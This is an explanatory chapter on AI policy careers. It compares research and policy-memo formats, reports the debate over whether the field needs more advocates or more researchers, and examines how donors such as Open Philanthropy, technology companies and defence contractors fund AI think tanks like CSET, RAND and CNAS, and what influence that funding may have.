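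Quick work can mislead even when its author is generally careful. Segerie searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and found that only one used the word "takeover", which seemed to show that almost nobody was discussing catastrophic risks. A reader then used an AI model to check every submission and found that 108, about 7 per cent, raised loss of control over AI or something similar. Segerie agreed that the search had been too narrow, but maintained that under 1 per cent discussed human extinction or disempowerment. An official who saw only the first number would have underestimated how many submissions raised concerns about loss of control.

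### The same question in three formats

An example with invented numbers shows what gets lost between research and policy. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether exported AI chips should have to report their location, so that officials can tell when smugglers have taken them to China. She estimates that smugglers move 100,000 chips a year, but the true figure could be anywhere from 30,000 to 250,000. She thinks location checks would stop 40 per cent of them, but the share could be anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent. Her best guess is therefore that the checks would stop 40,000 chips a year, with a possible range of 3,000 to 175,000.

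| | Journal article | Think tank report | One-page memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 18 months, with peer review | Five months | Two days, once the report exists |
| Reader | Other researchers | Congressional staff, agency analysts, journalists | One Commerce Department official |
| What it keeps | The data, the method and every assumption | The range, the main assumptions, the costs and the alternatives | The recommendation, the best guess and the legal authority to act |
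| What it loses | A clear recommendation, and perhaps the policy window | Most of the technical checks | Nearly all the evidence |

Now suppose that spending the same money on inspectors would stop 20,000 chips. Location checks would stop twice as many on the best guess of 40,000, but far fewer at the bottom of the range, which is 3,000. If the memo gives only the best guess, the official may order a costly national scheme based on a number that could be wrong by a factor of ten. Even a single-page memo has room to add that the checks might stop as few as 3,000 chips and to recommend trying them for six months first. But the researcher can only write that if she has done the longer analysis or knows someone who has.

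### More advocates or more researchers?

Some people in AI policy think the field has plenty of analysis but too few people willing to press for action on it. One is Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe (2025) says that the field has about three researchers for every advocate and that this is backwards. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers on American AI governance and 55.75 advocates.

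Green-Lowe argues that research changes policy only when somebody takes it to a decision-maker, so he thinks another researcher adds little when there are few advocates. He also found that officials often lacked basic facts. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, which he could tell them without any new research.

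The count is rough. Green-Lowe sorted people by job title, using websites and LinkedIn, and didn't publish his list. He left out his own staff of ten, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio from 3.6 researchers per advocate to about 3.1. He also had an interest in the answer, since the series opened with an appeal for donations to his group. A more serious problem is that many think tank researchers brief officials themselves. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming they spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals, which still leaves nearly three researchers per advocate. But those two numbers are guesses, and the carpenter comparison doesn't show what the right ratio is. One good report can serve any number of advocates, which suggests that a field needs few researchers. Most reports fail, though, so it may take many attempts to produce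 one that drafters use.

Critics pointed to *AI 2027*, a heavily researched scenario of rapid AI progress that reached Vice President Vance. Green-Lowe replied that the scenario was an advocacy document, with the research on supporting pages for readers who wanted it. Both sides have a point, because the story got the attention and the research made it harder to dismiss.

A deeper disagreement is over whether anyone knows enough to press for laws yet. Green-Lowe argues in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) that some policies are clearly better than nothing, such as making a developer get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model. Segerie, who runs an advocacy-minded think tank in France and admits to having "skin in this game", agrees and would like at least as many advocates as researchers. The former White House adviser Dean Ball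 worries that early laws will lock in the wrong approach. Much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is, and how soon. Someone who puts the chance near 50 per cent will accept a flawed law that someone who puts it at 1 per cent would reject.

Advocacy can also backfire. One commenter on Green-Lowe's essay argued that AI safety was fairly neutral politically until the Biden administration adopted some of its proposals, which was enough to turn Republicans against them. Green-Lowe thought Republicans were less opposed than that, and blamed advocates for backing an executive order without Republican support. He wanted every bill to have sponsors from both parties.

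His own group spent much of its time drafting legislation for use after a crisis. This approach is close to the economist Milton Friedman's view that governments in a crisis use whatever ideas are lying around. Segerie adds that they choose ideas whose supporters they already know and trust. A researcher can prepare for this without becoming a lobbyist. Green-Lowe suggests that researchers who spend four weeks on a paper spend another eight hours getting it to someone with the authority to act on it.

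## Who pays for the research, and how far does the money shape it?

Think tanks that study AI get their money from foundations, rich individuals, companies and governments. One unusually important donor is Coefficient Giving, which made most of its grants under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving provided almost all of CSET's funding in the early years and has supported most of the other six organisations.

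### The seven organisations' funders

Open Philanthropy launched CSET in January 2019 with a $55 million grant and added $42 million in 2021. CSET says this brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. Open Philanthropy's share comes to $97 million, so other donors supplied very little. Most of the 2021 money seems to be a three-year grant of $38.92 million, recorded in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2021) by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

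Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is not listed under either name among CSET's 2025 donors. The two largest donors were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. This doesn't prove that Coefficient Giving has stopped supporting CSET, because a think tank can spend an old grant for years. But CSET would find it hard to replace that money with ordinary foundation grants. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024) records $275,000 for twelve months of CSET's work. CSET would need about fifty grants of that size each year to match the annual average from Open Philanthropy's two grants over seven years.

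A longer list on CSET's *Funding Policy* page also includes past donors but gives no dates. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top bracket, $10 million or more. The lower brackets include the Musk Foundation, Microsoft, the data company Scale AI and a safety fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up.

RAND and CNAS rely on other sources. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* adds up the money that 50 American think tanks, including RAND, received from government and the defence industry. Senator Ted Cruz gave a figure for RAND's philanthropic funding in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). CNAS lists its donors by donation range.

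| Organisation and period | Foundations and individuals | Governments and companies |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2025 | Craig Falls, $1 million or more; Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation, $100,000–999,999 each | Google.org, $1 million or more; Apple and the defence contractor Leidos, $15,000–99,999 each; Nvidia, under $15,000 |
| RAND, 2019–2023 | Open Philanthropy, $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk | US government, $1.4 billion |
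| CNAS, October 2023 to September 2024 | Open Philanthropy, Carnegie Corporation and Smith Richardson Foundation, $500,000 or more each | Amazon, Microsoft, Northrop Grumman and a Pentagon agency, $500,000 or more each; Google, $250,000–499,999; Meta, Nvidia, Japan and Taiwan, $100,000–249,999 each |

Open Philanthropy's $16 million was about 6 per cent of what RAND got from the government in an average year. Open Philanthropy's share of the AI programme's budget matters more to an AI researcher at RAND, and it could be many times higher.

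IAPS got its first money through Rethink Priorities, a research group linked to the effective altruism movement, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Rethink Priorities had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. IFP, CLTR and GovAI also rely mainly on philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy has given grants to IFP and GovAI.

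Coefficient Giving also funds some of the career advice that leads people to these employers. 80,000 Hours calls it "our main funder" in its guide to AI policy research, which recommends five of the seven organisations. The disclaimer is next to Coefficient Giving's own entry, so someone who reads only about CSET could miss it. 80,000 Hours also recommends the Horizon Fellowship, which Coefficient Giving helped to start. A graduate could follow the guide, win the fellowship and join a think tank, with each step partly funded by the same couple. The recommendations may still be right, and 80,000 Hours leaves out CNAS, which Coefficient Giving also funds. But a recommendation from 80,000 Hours and a grant from Coefficient Giving are not independent evidence that an employer is good.

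### Influence without instructions

Donors can shape research without asking for a particular conclusion, most simply by choosing the subject. Open Philanthropy gave its 2021 grant to CSET for general support, but Good Ventures adds that the money was meant particularly for work on security and AI. CSET's researchers could reach any conclusion about AI, but they had less freedom to decide that another subject mattered more.

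Hiring has a similar effect. A director with a grant to study catastrophic risks will tend to hire people who already worry about them, and those people can then write what they think. Outside fellowships add another filter, because their staff choose candidates before a think tank meets them. Researchers who say that no donor has ever told them what to write are often telling the truth, but funding can still shape the research by affecting who is chosen to do it.

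Self-censorship is harder to see. A researcher may drop a critical paragraph, or a whole project, because a donor might object. The Quincy Institute argues that this happens and that donors know money buys access. It quotes a foreign government's internal report that described funding think tanks as a way to gain access. Companies that join the corporate programme at CNAS get private briefings, monthly conference calls and access to its experts. An expert who hears from the same few companies every month may come to find their worries more reasonable, even if the companies never mention a report.

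Fundraising also takes time and affects which questions seem worth asking. A director who needs three grants a year will notice which topics attract funding. In 2021 Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, said that CSET's model let researchers pursue the most important topics without being "wedded to short-term project deliverables". That freedom is an advantage of a large grant from one donor, but when the grant is up for renewal, the whole organisation depends on one decision.

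Pressure can also come from a manager. In *The Ideas Industry*, Daniel Drezner recalls that at least once he felt his boss at a think tank was trying to reverse-engineer a report, starting with the conclusions he wanted and checking that the analysis fitted them. Drezner doesn't mention a donor in the anecdote. The boss may have been thinking of a funder or an official, or he may have been sure he was right.

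### Open Philanthropy, Horizon and RAND

In October 2023 the Washington news outlet *Politico* published an investigation of Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy, which Lazzaro (2023) summarised for *Fortune* in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help him write AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. A fellow in a fourth senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to cover such salaries.

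Critics quoted by *Politico* feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term dangers and away from rules that would constrain companies now. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that Open Philanthropy favoured licences for AI developers because only a few large firms, including ones in its own network, could cope with them. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in the right-wing magazine *The New American*, repeats her argument.

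Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said Horizon's founders first ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He denied that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon says it aims to bring technical knowledge to policymakers who lack it, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023).

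Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert goes too far. Open Philanthropy had publicly posted the names and placements of the first 15 fellows and called the programme "our Technology Policy Fellowship". But Levine's answer addresses who picks the fellows, not the dependence on money. Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Grantable, a site that compiles tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage giving accounts for other people, so the original donors of almost half the money aren't visible.

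In December 2023, *Politico* reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, especially for the section that required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday responded that RAND exists to do research and share it. RAND also described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, and later told Fox News that its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had "no role" in crafting the order. These answers are compatible with *Politico*'s report, since RAND's staff could have written drafts without him.

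In September 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the matter in a letter to Matheny, which the committee published. He noted that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made in testimony about a month earlier. He also wrote that Matheny sat on the boards of Horizon and of the trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic. But according to Anthropic, Matheny had left the trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role and to name the staff who had worked on the order and anyone at RAND whom another organisation had paid. As a member of the minority, he could not force RAND to hand over the documents he requested.

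Cruz's letter is partisan. He spends much of it accusing the Biden administration of censorship, and he wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, when Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of its money. But he also asked reasonable questions. RAND's drafts are good evidence that RAND influenced the order but weak evidence that Open Philanthropy did, because RAND's staff may have held the same views before the grant arrived. To establish Open Philanthropy's influence, someone would have to show that RAND would have recommended something else without the money.

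### The dispute over Anthropic

The argument resumed in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner published *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The article used government records to describe how Matheny, while working in the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Moskovitz, whose foundation was then paying for nearly all of CSET, had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep chip controls.

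Some details weaken the charge. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government repaid it every month, so CSET's donor did not pay for his time in the White House. CSET also published its case for chip controls in April 2020, before Anthropic existed, so a stake in Anthropic can't explain why CSET's researchers took that position. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. According to the article itself, donors often back people who already agree with them.

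Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer stands to profit personally, but if the charity keeps the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well, and some of the organisations it funds study how governments should regulate Anthropic. A researcher at one of them might reasonably want to know how the charity plans to handle that possible conflict.

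### Defence and technology money at CNAS

CNAS has faced the same suspicion about different donors. Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021) presents research by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, which questioned whether CNAS was publishing reports that favoured its donors, among them defence companies and foreign governments, without mentioning their support. By then, at least 16 people with past ties to CNAS had joined the Biden administration.

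Some of CNAS's written rules bear on the charge. It sends every donor an acceptance letter stating that CNAS keeps full control over any content the gift helps to pay for. It takes no institutional positions, publishes a list of donors each year and as a general policy refuses anonymous gifts, with exceptions for some individuals. But a yearly list does not resolve the specific complaint, because someone reading a CNAS report on drones needs to know, in that report, whether a drone maker helped to pay for it.

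The Quincy Institute has the best figures on defence money. It used think tanks' own disclosures and counted only the minimum where they gave a range. By this count, CNAS received $6.6 million from Pentagon contractors between 2019 and 2023, second only to the Atlantic Council. Cause IQ puts CNAS's total revenue at $14.4 million in the year to September 2023, so contractors supplied roughly 9 per cent or more of its income in an average year. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* describes a 2026 update that extends the count to 75 think tanks and again places CNAS among the top recipients.

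The tracker covers only foreign governments, the US government and defence contractors, so it misses many funders that matter for AI policy, including philanthropists such as Moskovitz and most technology companies. Applying the same cautious method to the CNAS list for 2023–24 gives a total of at least $1.55 million from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia. That is slightly more than the defence contractors' yearly average, and these companies have a great deal to gain or lose from AI rules.

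The Quincy Institute opposes what it calls an overly militarised foreign policy, and it chose the donors it tracks partly for that reason. It also publishes *Responsible Statecraft*, so the two sources are not independent critics. It suggests that contractors' money might explain why so many think tanks backed the war with Iran. That is possible, but contractors also have good reason to give to think tanks that were already hawkish.

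The think tanks that answered the Quincy Institute mostly defended keeping some donors' names private. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities said it respects any donor's request for confidentiality unless the law requires disclosure. The Peterson Institute for International Economics said very few donors ask for it. Many of the least open think tanks replied that their scholars had complete intellectual freedom, which outsiders can't check without knowing who the donors are.

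None of this evidence shows that a donor changed a finding at any of the seven organisations. The tracker counts gifts but does not test whether they affected conclusions. A proper test might compare what the same researchers wrote before and after a large gift, or compare think tanks that won a grant with similar ones that narrowly missed it. Even then, a study of published reports would miss any that went unwritten because of a donor.

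CSET provides a little evidence against funder influence. Nvidia gave it money in 2025, and in December of that year two CSET researchers argued publicly against letting Nvidia sell better chips to China. But the gift was under $15,000, so CSET risked little by annoying Nvidia. Publishing a report that angered Open Philanthropy in 2021 would have tested its independence much more.

### What safeguards catch

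Disclosure is the most common safeguard, but its quality varies. The Quincy Institute scores think tanks out of five. It gives one point each for publishing a list of donors, naming everyone who gives $10,000 or more, and updating the list yearly, then two points for exact amounts or one for at least four ranges. CNAS scores four because it gives ranges. Its top range has no ceiling, so readers can't tell a gift of $500,000 from one of $5 million. The Niskanen Center (2026), another Washington think tank, updates its list monthly with exact sums and dates, but it would also score four because the list includes an anonymous gift of $500,000.

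Outside review is better at catching bad arguments than at catching bias in the choice of projects. Three reviewers read CSET's study of Chinese military contracts and could have objected if the data did not support the conclusions. But they could not tell whether CSET should have been studying something else, or whether a colleague had quietly dropped an awkward project.

A think tank with several donors can more easily withstand losing one. The mix helps most when the donors want different things. CNAS, for example, takes money from both Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, and Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the research behind the export restrictions. The mix helps less on military spending, because CNAS's donors Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin, Boeing and RTX would all welcome more of it. Money can also reach a think tank through another organization, so a donor list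 may not show its original source. CNAS's donors include CSET, which gave $100,000 to $249,999 in a period when its own largest backer was Open Philanthropy.

Written promises of editorial independence protect a report once work has started. If a donor tries to rewrite a chapter, the director can point to the promise. But it doesn't oblige the donor to give again, and everyone involved knows this. CSET also keeps a register of its employees' outside interests, reviews it regularly and can take someone off a project. This would identify an analyst who owned Nvidia shares, but it isn't designed to identify an institution's dependence on a donor. Because the register is internal, outsiders can't see how often it leads to action.

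### Questions to ask before accepting a post

Candidates can look up donor lists and grant records before an interview. They have to ask about the rest, and a specific example is more useful than a general assurance of independence.

- Who pays for this post, and when does the grant end? A programme with one funder and eight months of money left is a different job from the one in the advertisement.
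- Who chose the team's last three topics? If a client or donor did, ask whether the team has ever turned one down.
- Has the team published anything that a large donor disliked, and what happened next? A director who can't think of a case may have very tolerant donors, or a very cautious team.
- Who can delay or stop a report after it has passed review, and do funders see drafts?
- Does each report name the people who paid for it, or does the reader have to search a yearly list?
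- How much of their time do people at this level spend raising money?

Former junior staff are often the best people to ask about funders' influence, since they no longer need the director's approval and may remember which projects were never published.
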